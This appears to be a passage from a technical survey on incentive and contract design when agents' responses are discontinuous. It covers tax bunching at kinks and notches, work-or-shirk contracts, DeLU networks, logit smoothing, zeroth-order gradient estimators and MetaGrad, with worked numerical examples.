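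An equilibrium can be a smooth function of the incentive even when the payoffs are not smooth. If the planner taxes each sale by t, competition drives both shops' prices down to t, so the sensitivity of the equilibrium price to the tax is 1. Gradient steps on the realised payoffs would never reach this equilibrium. The cheaper shop's payoff rises with its price and the other shop's is flat, so the steps raise the lower price until it overtakes the higher one, then raise the other shop's price. Both prices climb towards the most that the customer will pay.

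### How people respond to kinks and notches

Economists have looked for these responses in tax records. With brackets of 10% and 40%, the earlier model predicts that everyone with a skill between 11.1 and 16.7 will earn exactly 10, a pattern called bunching. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. Taxpayers also bunched at the income where tax first becomes due, but at no other kink. The self-employed may have bunched partly by adjusting the income they reported, since a simple model of tax evasion can explain their response. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) found clear bunching among self-employed Norwegians at a kink in their tax schedule, but the underlying response to tax rates was small.

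A jump in the tax schedule, which economists call a notch, has a much stronger effect. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied Pakistan's income tax, where crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. Suppose the rate is 5% for incomes up to 100 and 7.5% for higher incomes. Someone who earns 100 keeps 95, while someone who earns 102 keeps only 94.35. Nobody should choose an income between 100 and 102.7, because earning exactly 100 takes less work and leaves at least as much money.

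The notch also affects people further up the income scale. In Kleven and Waseem's model, the size of the response depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which income falls when people keep 1% less of each extra unit they earn. With an elasticity of 0.2, everyone who would have earned between 100 and 112.4 under a flat 5% tax reduces their income to 100, and no one earns between 100 and about 111.8. If the higher rate applied only to income above 100, the schedule would have a kink instead of a notch, and only people who would have earned between 100 and 100.5 would reduce their income to 100.

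Pakistani tax records show this contrast. Taxpayers bunched below the notches and were scarce above them, although the estimated elasticities were only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and smaller for wage earners. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose between the old schedule and one with kinks. Having this choice in effect replaced each notch with two kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and any bunching at the kinks was too small to be statistically significant.

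But many people didn't respond at all. If people could adjust their incomes freely, the ranges that nobody should choose would be empty. In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, the published version of the study, Kleven and Waseem estimate that about 90% of the wage earners in these ranges, and 50% to 80% of the self-employed, did not react to the notch. Without the frictions that kept people from adjusting, bunching would have been about ten times as large among wage earners and two to five times as large among the self-employed. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to end up in these ranges, so the lack of response may be partly because taxpayers need time to learn the rules. A planner that assumed best responses would have predicted the right direction but greatly overestimated the size of the response, at least in the short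 run.

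## What happens when agents choose from a finite list of actions?

When agents choose from a finite list of actions, such as working or shirking, randomising smooths their expected payoffs, as in Escape Room. This answers part of Yang and colleagues' objection, but the action an agent prefers can still change abruptly with the incentive.

### Smooth payoffs from any reward table

Suppose two agents each pick an action from a list, and G1(a, b) is agent 1's reward when it picks a and agent 2 picks b. If they pick these actions with probabilities p1(a) and p2(b), agent 1's expected payoff is

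Σ_a Σ_b p1(a)·p2(b)·G1(a, b).

Agent 1's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, whatever numbers the table contains. The slope with respect to p1(a) is the average reward from action a, given how agent 2 plays. Linear payoffs meet the convexity condition, so the solutions of the VI are exactly the Nash equilibria. The same holds for more than two agents.

A linear payoff has no curvature, so unless two actions tie for best, an agent puts all its probability on the best one. A small change in the incentive then leaves its choice the same. When a different action becomes the best, all the probability moves to it at once.

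### A contract with a jump

Suppose a planner hires an agent for a project that is worth 10 to the planner if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can shirk, which costs it nothing and succeeds with probability 0.2, or work, which costs it 1 and succeeds with probability 0.7. The planner can't see which it does, so it pays f if the project succeeds. If the agent works with probability p, its expected payoff is

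0.2f + p(0.5f − 1).

This is a polynomial in p and f. The agent shirks if f is below 2 and works if f is above 2. At exactly 2 it is indifferent, and contract theorists usually adopt the optimistic convention that the agent works.

| Payment f | Agent's payoff from shirking | Agent's payoff from working | Choice | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | shirk | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | shirk | 1.80 |
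| 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.33 | shirk | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | work | 5.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.10 | work | 4.90 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 2.50 | work | 3.50 |

The planner earns 0.2(10 − f) when the payment f is below 2 and 0.7(10 − f) when it is 2 or more. The slope is −0.2 below 2 and −0.7 above it, so following the gradient always lowers the payment. The planner's only reason to pay is to make the agent switch actions, and the derivative doesn't include that switch.

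Suppose the planner uses gradient ascent with a step size of 1. Starting from f = 1, the payment falls by 0.2 per step and reaches zero after five steps, where the planner earns 2. Starting from f = 3, the payment falls to 2.3 and then 1.6. The planner's payoff rises from 4.90 to 5.39, then drops to 1.68 because the agent has stopped working. The payment then continues down to zero. Smaller steps only delay the drop, because the slope just above f = 2 is still −0.7.

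The bonus in the previous section also made the agent's response jump, but there the agent's own payoff jumped at the target. Here the planner pays for a random outcome, so the agent's expected payoff is smooth, and the response jumps only because the agent must either work or shirk.

Gradients can work well when effort is continuous. Suppose the agent could choose any success probability q from 0.2 to 1 at a cost of 4(q − 0.2)², which is still 0 at 0.2 and 1 at 0.7. It would choose q = 0.2 + f/8, and gradient ascent with small steps would lead the planner to a payment of 4.2 from any starting point. Galanti, Bookseller and Ray (2025), in *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization*, use implicit differentiation for such contracts and recover the known solutions of a classic model. They assume that the agent's payoff is strictly concave near its best action,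 because the sensitivity formula divides by the second derivative. That derivative is −8 here, which gives the correct sensitivity of 1/8. For the agent that can only work or shirk, the second derivative with respect to p is zero.

### Why the best contract is at a boundary

The same pattern holds for any finite list of actions and outcomes, as Wang, Dütting and colleagues (2023) show in *Deep Contract Design via Discontinuous Networks*. Let a contract pay f_j for outcome j, which is worth v_j to the planner and has probability q_ij under action i. The agent prefers action i to action k when

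Σ_j q_ij·f_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj·f_j − c_k,

where c_i is the cost of action i. These inequalities are linear in the payments, so the contracts that lead to action i form a region with flat sides. Within the region the planner earns Σ_j q_ij(v_j − f_j), which is also linear in the payments.

At a boundary between regions, the planner's payoff can jump. The planner's and agent's payoffs add up to the surplus, which is the expected value of the outcome minus the cost of the action. The agent is indifferent at the boundary, so its payoff is the same on both sides, and the planner's payoff jumps by the difference in surplus. In the example, working creates a surplus of 7 − 1 = 6 and shirking creates 2. At f = 2 the agent gets 0.4 either way, so the planner gets 5.6 if the agent works and 1.6 if it shirks.

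The best contract is always on the boundary of a region, counting the limits that stop payments from going below zero as boundaries. If it were strictly inside a region, the planner could lower every payment f_j by a small multiple of q_ij. The agent would still choose action i, and the planner would pay less. A gradient method that looks for a point with zero slope therefore won't find the best contract. *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) makes the same observation about boundaries for agents that can combine several actions.

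### Exact methods

If the planner knows the costs and probabilities, it doesn't need a gradient. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1983 how to solve the problem one action at a time, and Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe the resulting algorithm in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*. For each action, a linear program finds the cheapest non-negative payments that make the agent prefer that action to the others. The planner then chooses the most profitable of these contracts. In the work-or-shirk example, the cheapest contract for shirking pays nothing and earns the planner 2, while the cheapest for working pays 2 on success and earns the planner 5.6.

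Their survey includes an example with three actions and three outcomes, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the planner.

| Action | Cost | Probabilities of 0, 1 and 7 | Planner's expected value | Lowest expected payment | Planner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 1/6, 5/6 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing otherwise. It leaves the agent indifferent between actions 2 and 3, so it is again on a boundary. No contract can induce an action if a mixture of other actions produces the same outcomes at a lower average cost, because the agent always prefers at least one action in the mixture.

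With n actions and m outcomes, the planner solves n linear programs, each with m payments and n − 1 comparisons between actions. This takes polynomial time, but there are many more programs if the agent may be any of several types with different costs and probabilities. *Bayesian Agency* (2021) solves one program for every way of assigning actions to types, so ten actions and 20 types require 10^20 programs. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) proves that the problem with types is APX-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best contract unless P equals NP.

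Teams are hard for a different reason, which is that the planner must choose which agents to hire. Suppose success is worth 1, two agents can each work at a cost of 0.1, and the project succeeds with probability 0.5 if one works, 0.8 if both do and 0 if neither does. An agent works only if its share of the reward times its contribution to the probability covers its cost. A lone worker contributes 0.5 and needs a share of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the planner keeps 0.8·0.5 = 0.4. If both work, each contributes only 0.3 and needs a third of the reward, which leaves the planner 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, so it should hire only one. With 20 candidates there are about a million possible teams, and Dütting and colleagues report that finding the best one is NP-hard even when contributions add up. When contributions shrink as the team grows, polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best payoff.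 For contracts with several agents and many outcomes, Thoma and colleagues knew of no implementable algorithm before Deep Incentive Design.

A mixed-integer program handles the agent's choice in a single problem. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) uses one for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Each follower action j gets a variable b_j that is 0 or 1, and the constraints are

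y_j ≤ b_j and loss_j ≤ M(1 − b_j),

where y_j is the probability of action j, loss_j is what the follower would lose by choosing it instead of its best action, and M is a number at least as large as any possible loss. If b_j is 1, the loss must be zero. If b_j is 0, the follower never uses the action. This describes the best response exactly, jumps included, but in the worst case the solver has to search through a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of these variables.

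### Learning the planner's payoff, with its jumps

The exact methods need the agent's costs and the outcome probabilities. Wang and colleagues consider a planner that knows neither but has a sample of contracts and its expected payoff from each. The planner trains a neural network on this sample to predict its expected payoff for a given contract.

An ordinary network is a poor fit for this. In a ReLU network, the most common kind, each unit outputs either its input or zero, whichever is larger, so every unit is either on or off. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of the contract. The planner's payoff is also linear in pieces, but it jumps between them, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only approximate each jump with a steep ramp. The best contract is at one of these ramps. In the work-or-shirk example, a planner who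 relied on a network whose ramp ended at 1.95 would pay 1.95 and earn 1.61.

Wang and colleagues' Discontinuous ReLU (DeLU) network adds a second network, which takes the first network's pattern of on and off units and outputs a constant to add to the prediction. The constant can change when the pattern does, so the prediction can jump. In the work-or-shirk example, two units are enough to reproduce the planner's payoff exactly. The first is on for every positive payment and contributes −0.2f. The second turns on at f = 2 and contributes −0.5(f − 2). The second network adds 2 when the second unit is off and 6 when it is on.

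After training, the planner searches the network for the best contract, one linear piece at a time. Each on/off pattern of the units corresponds to one piece, and a linear program finds the best contract on it. A network with 32 units has up to 2^32 patterns, about 4.3 billion. Many of them can't occur if there are few outcomes, and for larger problems Wang and colleagues solve only the pieces that contain a sampled contract. A faster version replaces the linear programs with gradient steps and adds a penalty that grows near the edge of a piece to keep the search inside. In both versions the planner compares pieces by predicted payoff, so it never needs a gradient across a jump.

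They tested the method on random problems with up to 256 actions and 100 outcomes, training each network on 50,000 contracts. On average, DeLU's contracts earned 28% more than those from a ReLU network of the same size, and 24% more than the best contract in the training data. The second comparison matters more, because a planner could use that contract without training a network. DeLU typically achieved 87% to 97% of the true optimum when it searched with linear programs, depending on how the actions' costs were generated. The gradient version did about 8% worse but cut search time by 50% to 90%.

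DeLU can still put a jump in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues found that, for most problems, over 80% of the contracts on true boundaries were also on the network's boundaries. The resulting contracts were better where this share was higher. The training data was unusually good, because each sample gave the planner's exact expected payoff. A real planner sees only one outcome each time it offers a contract, so it would need many trials to estimate each of those 50,000 payoffs.

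### Paying slightly more than the minimum

Near a jump, an error in one direction does much more harm than an error in the other. In the work-or-shirk example, the planner loses 0.07 by paying 2.1 instead of 2, but almost 4 by paying 1.9. A planner that is unsure of the threshold should therefore pay a little more than its best estimate of it.

Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, build this margin into the contract. They assume that the agent may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best, and that it picks the one that is worst for the planner. To rule out shirking, the planner needs 0.5f − 1 to be at least δ, so it pays 2 + 2δ and earns 5.6 − 1.4δ. With δ = 0.1 it pays 2.2 and earns 5.46. When rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that the best robust contract earns at least

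OPT − 2√δ + δ,

where OPT is the planner's payoff when the agent responds exactly. Dividing the example's amounts by 10 gives OPT = 0.56 and δ = 0.01, so the bound is 0.37, well below the 0.546 that the planner actually gets. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best robust contract, again by solving a set of linear programs.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, apply contracts to tasks with many steps, where the planner offers a new contract in each state. Their algorithm estimates each action's long-run value to the agent and uses these estimates in the linear program that sets the payments. Small errors in the estimates could make the agent choose a different action, so they propose small extra payments, which they call nudging. In randomly generated decision trees, the planner earned within 1% to 2% of the optimum even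 without nudging, although the learned contracts targeted the right action in only about 90% of states. The errors were probably in states that the agent rarely reached or that mattered little.

Ivanov and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so both do better if each leaves the other's coins alone. The planner got them to do this with payments of just over 30% of their total reward. A simpler scheme that gave the agents a fixed share of the total reward achieved much less with the same budget. On a smaller grid, the contracts needed a form of nudging to work well.

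If a contract has only one number, the planner can try many values. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent is a trained program that chooses between language models of different sizes to solve maths problems. A planner that tried 21 shares of the reward over 3,000 rounds settled on one close to the theoretical best. In the work-or-shirk example, 21 evenly spaced payments from 0 to 10 would include the best one. If the threshold fell between two of them, the next payment up would be at most 0.5 too high and would cost the planner at most 0.35 extra.

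Trial and error becomes far slower when a contract has many separate payments. Dütting and colleagues compare worst-case regret, where regret is the amount the planner loses by not using the best contract from the start. If the contract pays a fixed share of the reward, the best algorithms need about eight times as many rounds to halve the average regret per round. If it sets separate payments for ten outcomes, every algorithm needs at least about 4,000 times as many. But a fixed share can earn the planner less. In the example with three actions, the best fixed share earns 3 instead of 3.5.

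### Smoothing the agent's choice

Another approach is to keep the gradient and replace the exact best response with the quantal response that Ling and colleagues used, also called a logit response. A temperature τ controls how much the agent randomises. In the work-or-shirk example, the agent works with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.5f − 1)/τ)).

The reward for randomising, which is τ times the entropy of the agent's choice, supplies the missing curvature: the second derivative with respect to p becomes −τ/(p(1 − p)) instead of zero. Implicit differentiation then gives

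dp/df = 0.5·p(1 − p)/τ.

At τ = 0.25 and f = 1, the agent works 12% of the time, and this probability rises at a rate of 0.21 per unit of payment. The slope of the planner's payoff is now +0.69 instead of −0.2. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent takes the payment from 1 to 1.69, 3.20, 3.06 and 3.08 before the payment settles at 3.07.

But if the agent actually responds exactly, the planner pays 1.07 more than necessary and earns 0.7(10 − 3.07) = 4.85 instead of 5.6. The planner pays extra because the smoothed agent works only half the time at a payment of 2, and a higher payment makes it less likely to shirk. An agent that responds exactly would never shirk at a payment of 2.

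The temperature determines how large this bias is and where gradient ascent can start. The table shows the planner's final payoff after gradient ascent with small steps, measured with an agent that responds exactly.

| Temperature | Starting payments from which ascent falls to 0 | Best payment for the smoothed agent | Planner's payoff with an exact agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | below 1.86 | 2.11 | 5.52 |
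| 0.1 | below 1.07 | 2.64 | 5.15 |
| 0.25 | below 0.10 | 3.07 | 4.85 |
| 0.5 | none | 3.24 | 4.73 |
| 1 | none | 2.37 | 5.34 |
| 1.2 | none | 1.65 | 1.67 |

At low temperatures, the bias is small, but the smoothed response is almost flat away from the threshold, so ascent from f = 1 fails at τ = 0.1. At high temperatures, ascent works from any starting point, but extra pay has so little effect on the smoothed agent that the planner offers less. At τ = 1, this happens to bring the payment closer to 2. At τ = 1.2, the payment falls below 2, so an exact agent shirks.

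Lowering the temperature in stages avoids this trade-off in this example. If the planner starts from a payment of zero at τ = 0.5, it reaches a payment of 3.24. As it then lowers τ and continues from there, the payment falls towards 2 from above. The steps must also shrink, because the slope near the threshold becomes very steep. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* uses this approach from ten random starting points. It then computes the follower's exact response to each result and keeps the strategy that gives the leader the highest payoff.

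The paper shows that the smoothed follower loses at most τ·log n by not responding exactly, where n is the number of actions. For two actions at τ = 0.25, this bound is 0.17. The leader can lose far more, because an action that is only slightly worse for the follower may be very bad for the leader. The paper's guarantee for the leader assumes that the exact response is unique and continuous, so that the smoothed response approaches it everywhere as τ falls. It also assumes that at least one run finds the global optimum of the smoothed problem. The contract example violates the continuity assumption. At f = 2, the smoothed agent works half the time at every temperature, while an exact agent that breaks the tie in the planner's favour always works.

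In the experiments, a defender assigned guards to between 40 and 400 targets, and an attacker chose one to attack. The gradient method finished much earlier than the exact mixed-integer program on small and medium problems and gave broadly similar results. On the largest problems, both methods reached the one-hour limit, and neither was consistently better. The exact solver's results varied more.

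A logit response can be a model of behavior as well as an approximation. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) uses it to model followers who make mistakes, and the leader needs to know how error-prone they are. The same formula can describe many agents who respond exactly but have different costs. With two actions, each contract sets a threshold that separates the types who work from those who don't (*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, 2026). If the cost of working follows a logistic distribution with mean 1 and scale 0.25, the share of agents who work is exactly the logit formula with τ = 0.25. The best payment is then 3.07 and earns 4.49 per agent. If the planner treated everyone as the average agent, it would pay 2, only half the agents would work, and it would earn 3.60 per agent.

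## Can the planner find a good direction without differentiating the rules?

Smoothing the agent's choice gives the planner a gradient, but that gradient is for an agent that may randomise more than the real one. The planner can instead leave the game unchanged, try slightly different incentives and work out a good direction from the resulting payoffs. These methods are called zeroth-order because they use only a function's values, whereas first-order methods use its derivatives.

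### Averaging over random incentives

Suppose the planner draws its incentive x from a distribution with density p(x; θ), where θ is the centre of the distribution. Let R(x) be the planner's payoff once the agents have responded. The expected payoff is

J(θ) = ∫ p(x; θ)·R(x) dx.

Here θ appears only in the density. Since ∂p/∂θ equals p·∂log p/∂θ, the slope is

dJ/dθ = E[R(x)·∂log p(x; θ)/∂θ].

The formula contains R but not its derivative, so R can have jumps. The factor ∂log p/∂θ is called the score, and the score-function estimator averages R times the score over a sample of draws. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this estimator REINFORCE, the name Ronald Williams gave it in 1992. For a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation σ, the score is (x − θ)/σ², so draws with high payoffs move θ towards them. Evolution strategies use the same formula, usually with random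 changes to all the parameters of a neural network.

In the threshold example, the agent works if the bonus is at least 1/2, and the planner then earns 1 minus the bonus. Otherwise the planner earns nothing. If the planner varies the bonus randomly around 0.45 with σ = 0.1, a draw of 0.55 earns 0.45 and contributes 0.45·0.1/0.01 = 4.5 to the average, while a draw of 0.35 contributes 0 because it earns nothing. Over many draws the average is 1.45, so the planner should raise the bonus, although the exact slope of its payoff at 0.45 is zero.

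The estimator gives the slope of the planner's payoff, averaged over bonuses drawn around 0.45. About 31% of the drawn bonuses already induce work, so raising them would only cost the planner more, which contributes −0.31. The boundary term contributes +1.76, which is the density of draws at 1/2 (3.52) times the planner's gain when the agent starts working (0.5).

A perturbation estimator compares payoffs on either side of the current incentive:

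[R(θ + η) − R(θ − η)]/(2η).

This is the exact slope of the average of R over the interval from θ − η to θ + η. When the interval shifts, it gains values at one end and loses them at the other, so R again does not have to be differentiable.

| Bonus | Exact slope | Score function, σ = 0.1 | Two-point difference, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1.45 | 2.25 |
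| 0.55 | −1 | 1.07 | 1.75 |
| 0.65 | −1 | −0.29 | −1 |
| 0.75 | −1 | −0.91 | −1 |

With small steps, the planner reaches a bonus of 0.6 using the two-point difference and about 0.63 using the score function. If it then pays exactly that bonus, it earns 0.4 in the first case and 0.37 in the second. With exact gradients, the planner would have cut the bonus until the agent stopped working.

The two-point method settles at 0.5 + η, so a smaller η brings the planner closer to the best bonus. However, the planner gets no signal when the bonus is below 0.5 − η. The normal distribution has no such cutoff, but at a bonus of 0.10 only about one draw in 30,000 would make the agent work.

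Estimates from few draws are noisy. At a bonus of 0.75, the average slope is −0.91 and the variance of a single estimate is 7.0. The usual remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every payoff. The score averages zero, so this doesn't change the expected estimate. Subtracting 0.25, the payoff at the centre, reduces the variance to 2.1, so the planner needs about 70% fewer draws for the same precision.

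### Perturbing many incentives at once

The two-point method extends to any number of incentives, n. Cui, Shanbhag and Yousefian (2021), in *Complexity guarantees for an implicit smoothing-enabled method for stochastic MPECs*, average the planner's loss h over a ball of radius η around the current incentives λ. If the ball moves slightly, the average changes only because points enter on one side and leave on the other. Its gradient therefore depends only on values of h on the surface of the ball:

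(n/η)·E[h(λ + ηu)·u],

where u is a random direction of length 1 and n/η is the ratio of the ball's surface to its volume. Since u averages to zero, the planner can subtract h(λ), which gives the estimate

g = (n/η)·(h(λ + ηu) − h(λ))·u.

This estimate takes two equilibria for any number of incentives n, but its noise grows with n. If h is linear with gradient G, the expected squared error of one estimate is (n − 1)|G|². With 1,000 tolls, the planner has to average about 1,000 directions before the typical error falls to the size of the gradient. That takes about as many equilibria as nudging the tolls one at a time. Where the equilibrium has a derivative, reverse-mode differentiation gives all 1,000 slopes from one equilibrium and one linear solve.

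### How do sampled slopes compare with exact ones?

Robotics researchers have studied this choice closely because many physics simulators can now differentiate their own output. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares the score-function estimator with a first-order one that averages exact derivatives over random draws. On smooth problems, the first-order estimator usually has less variance. On a step function, every sampled derivative is zero, so the estimate is wrong. Its measured variance is also zero, which gives no sign of the error.

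Replacing the jump with a steep ramp doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent in the bonus example aims for an effort of 1, its actual effort varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a bonus of 0.9 phases in over an effort range of 0.001. The true slope of its expected payoff is +2.6. Only about one sample in 250 lands on the ramp, where the slope is about 900, and the rest have slopes near −1. About two in three batches of 100 samples miss the ramp entirely, so their slopes average near −1 with little spread. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias.

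They bound the variance of the score-function estimator by a quantity that grows with the number of time steps and control inputs, but not with the steepness of the simulation. The estimator therefore has an advantage on stiff or chaotic systems. In one test, a block had to push another block to a target over 200 time steps. First-order estimates worked better when the contact behaved like a soft spring, and zeroth-order estimates worked better when the spring was 100 times stiffer. A first-order sample also takes more computation because it requires differentiating the whole simulation.

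They also propose a weighted average of the two estimators that puts less weight on the exact derivatives when the estimates disagree by more than a chosen tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and confirmed that jumps bias first-order estimates. But the tolerance needed retuning for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. They instead use a simple test with one setting for every task. If payoffs vary a lot between samples while their slopes barely vary, there is probably a jump nearby, and the method switches to the score function.

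On three standard simulated robots, however, variance mattered more than bias. Onoda and colleagues got strong results by weighting the two estimators according to their variance at each time step, with no test for jumps. This held even when they made contacts 10 times stiffer for one robot and 50 times stiffer for another. The finding may not carry over to incentive design, because a walking robot can learn a lot from the smooth parts of its motion, while the jump in the bonus example is the agent's only reason to work.

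### Zeroth-order methods for equilibrium problems

Cui and colleagues apply the ball estimate to MPECs whose lower level is strongly monotone. With bounded action sets and a smooth objective, the planner's loss is then Lipschitz but may have kinks. In each round, the planner draws a direction, computes the equilibrium at the current and the perturbed incentives, takes a step along the estimate, and projects the result onto the allowed incentives. When the loss is convex in the incentives, the step size and the radius η shrink over time.

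Averaging also helps the planner decide when to stop. In the example with a toll on agent 2, the slope of the loss x2 + t/3 jumps from −1/3 to 1/3 at the best toll of 6. When t is within η of 6, the slope of the averaged loss is (t − 6)/(3η), which shrinks to zero as t approaches 6.

The planner rarely has exact equilibria, and errors in them matter more as η shrinks. In the fishing ground, raising the toll by 0.01 lowers total use by about 0.007. If the solver's error in total use is 0.01, the difference between the two runs is mostly error. The bound on the squared error in the gradient is proportional to the squared equilibrium error divided by η², so halving η requires equilibria twice as accurate to keep the same bound. Because the projection method converges quickly when F is strongly monotone, the number of steps per equilibrium only has to grow with the logarithm of the round number.

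If the loss is convex and the equilibria are exact, the planner comes within ε of the best expected loss after at most

64n²L²D/ε²

rounds. L is the loss's Lipschitz constant, and D is half the largest squared distance from an allowed incentive to the best one. Approximate equilibria raise the power of n in the bound from two to four. If the loss isn't convex, the method finds a nearly stationary point of the averaged loss. An exact stationary point of that loss away from the limits on λ is stationary for the original one in a weak sense: some weighted average of its slopes within a distance of 2η is zero.

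These bounds are very loose. For one toll between 0 and 12 in the fishing ground, L is 8 and D is 40.5, so the bound on the number of rounds needed to come within 0.1 of the best welfare is 17 million. But with the theorem's step sizes and a small η, a toll that starts at zero reaches 2.74 after three rounds, which brings welfare within about 0.03 of the best.

The rates don't apply to the threshold bonus, because a function with a jump isn't Lipschitz. Shrinking η makes estimates near the jump larger instead of more precise. At a bonus of 0.5, the two-point difference is 2 for η = 0.1 and 24.5 for η = 0.01. A planner facing a jump would have to reduce its steps faster than η or stop shrinking η at some positive value.

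A planner that knows its own objective can also compute that objective's derivatives exactly and use perturbations only to estimate the agents' response, as *Black-Box Followers, White-Box Leaders* (2026) does. Suppose there are 100 incentives, and the direct part of the gradient is ten times as long as the part through the equilibrium and at right angles to it. Estimating only the part through the equilibrium, instead of the whole gradient, cuts the sampling variance by about 99%.

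*Incentive-Based Load Curtailment with Limited Information* (2026) does the same for a grid operator that pays users to cut their electricity use. The operator doesn't know the users' parameters, and the users' response isn't smooth. *Learning-Based Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking with Application to Demand-Side Energy Management* (2026) perturbs the whole objective instead. Its step sizes shrink like k^(−1/2) and its perturbations like k^(−1/4), where k is the round number, so after 10,000 rounds the steps are about a hundredth of their initial size and the perturbations about a tenth.

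Comparing two payoffs is harder when the game has several equilibria, because the agents may reach different ones in the two trials. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* addresses this with a small penalty that selects one equilibrium. The planner applies the penalty in both trials and reduces it from round to round. This avoids solving the selection problem exactly each time, but it biases the estimate.

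### Searching without any slope

When the planner has few incentives to set, it can do without the gradient. In *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Sison and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents learn by reinforcement learning until their behaviour settles, and the planner records its own payoff. It then uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a probabilistic model to the payoffs so far and picks the next incentive to try, the one with the greatest expected improvement on the best result.

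One test used part of London's road network, with 8 junctions and 13 roads. The planner's goal was to spread traffic evenly over a chosen set of roads. After 150 evaluations, it had found tolls on three roads that reduced congestion and clearly raised the drivers' total payoff. In another test, the planner steered 2,000 agents towards a target distribution over a map, and their final distribution closely matched it. The paper compares these results with the outcome without incentives, but not with other search methods.

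The theory covers potential games, in which a single function, the potential, changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. Mguni and colleagues assume Lipschitz rewards and state that the equilibria then vary continuously with the incentive. The game of standards is a counterexample. Its potential is 0 when both agents choose B, s − 2 when they differ and 2s − 1 when both choose A. The payoffs are smooth in the subsidy s, but agents who have settled on B jump to A when s passes 2. If the agents always reached the equilibrium with the highest potential, they would jump at s = 0.5. Bayesian optimisation can still find a good subsidy in such a game, but the proof that a best one exists no longer holds, and the smooth models it usually uses will represent the jump as a gradual change.

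### MetaGrad: differentiating the agents' learning

Yang and colleagues combine sampling with an exact derivative. Their method, MetaGrad, applies to agents that learn by policy gradient, meaning that they use the score function to improve their own policies. Let θ_i be the parameters of agent i's policy π_i, and let η now stand for the parameters of the planner's incentive function, usually a neural network. After an episode, the agent updates its policy to

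θ_i′ = θ_i + α·Σ_t ∇log π_i(a_t)·A_i,t(η),

where α is the learning rate, a_t is the action it took at time t, and A_i,t is its estimate of how much better that action was than average. The incentive affects A_i,t through the agent's reward. Differentiating the update gives

∂θ_i′/∂η = α·Σ_t ∇log π_i(a_t)·∂A_i,t/∂η.

The actions in this formula are recorded data, so the planner only needs the reward's derivative with respect to the incentive, not the actions. It can therefore handle a rule that opens a door only if enough agents pull a lever, or a tax bracket with an adjustable rate. In the bonus example, MetaGrad could adjust the size of the bonus but not the effort target, because the reward jumps when the target passes the agent's effort.

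One round works as follows:

1. The agents act under the current incentives, and each updates its policy.
2. They act again with the updated policies.
3. The planner uses this new episode to estimate how its payoff depends on the updated policies, again with the score function. It multiplies the result by ∂θ_i′/∂η, subtracts the slope of the incentives' cost and takes a step.
4. The agents reuse the new episode for their next update.

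In Escape Room, this gives the planner a signal that the equilibrium gradient lacks. Pulling the lever reduces an agent's reward by 1, so if the planner offers a bonus of less than 1 for it, nobody pulls the lever in equilibrium, and a slightly larger bonus changes nothing. But agents that are still learning pull it now and then. A larger bonus makes them more likely to pull it again, and the planner can measure this. The signal fades if the agents almost stop experimenting.

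With five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the planner can score at most just under 26. The three who leave earn 10 each, the two who pull lose 2 in total, and the planner pays out slightly more than 2. With ten agents and five pullers, the limit is just under 40. MetaGrad reached about 26 with five agents and about 40 with ten. In a version with two agents, it learned to pay slightly more than 1 to the agent that pulled and nothing to the one that left.

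The main comparison was a planner that learns by standard reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents. It succeeded in only one of eight runs, and that run used the same random seed as the search for the planner's settings, so the success may have come from tuning to that seed. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the delay between an incentive and its effect. The planner's reward in an episode reflects how the agents already behaved, but its incentives change their behaviour only after later updates, so a standard learner credits the wrong actions for the reward.

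In Cleanup, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and apples grow back more slowly as waste builds up. While one agent clears waste, the others can take the apples. MetaGrad paid one agent to clean while the other collected apples, which led to high total rewards. With the standard planner, both agents cleaned only occasionally and competed for the apples, and welfare stayed low.

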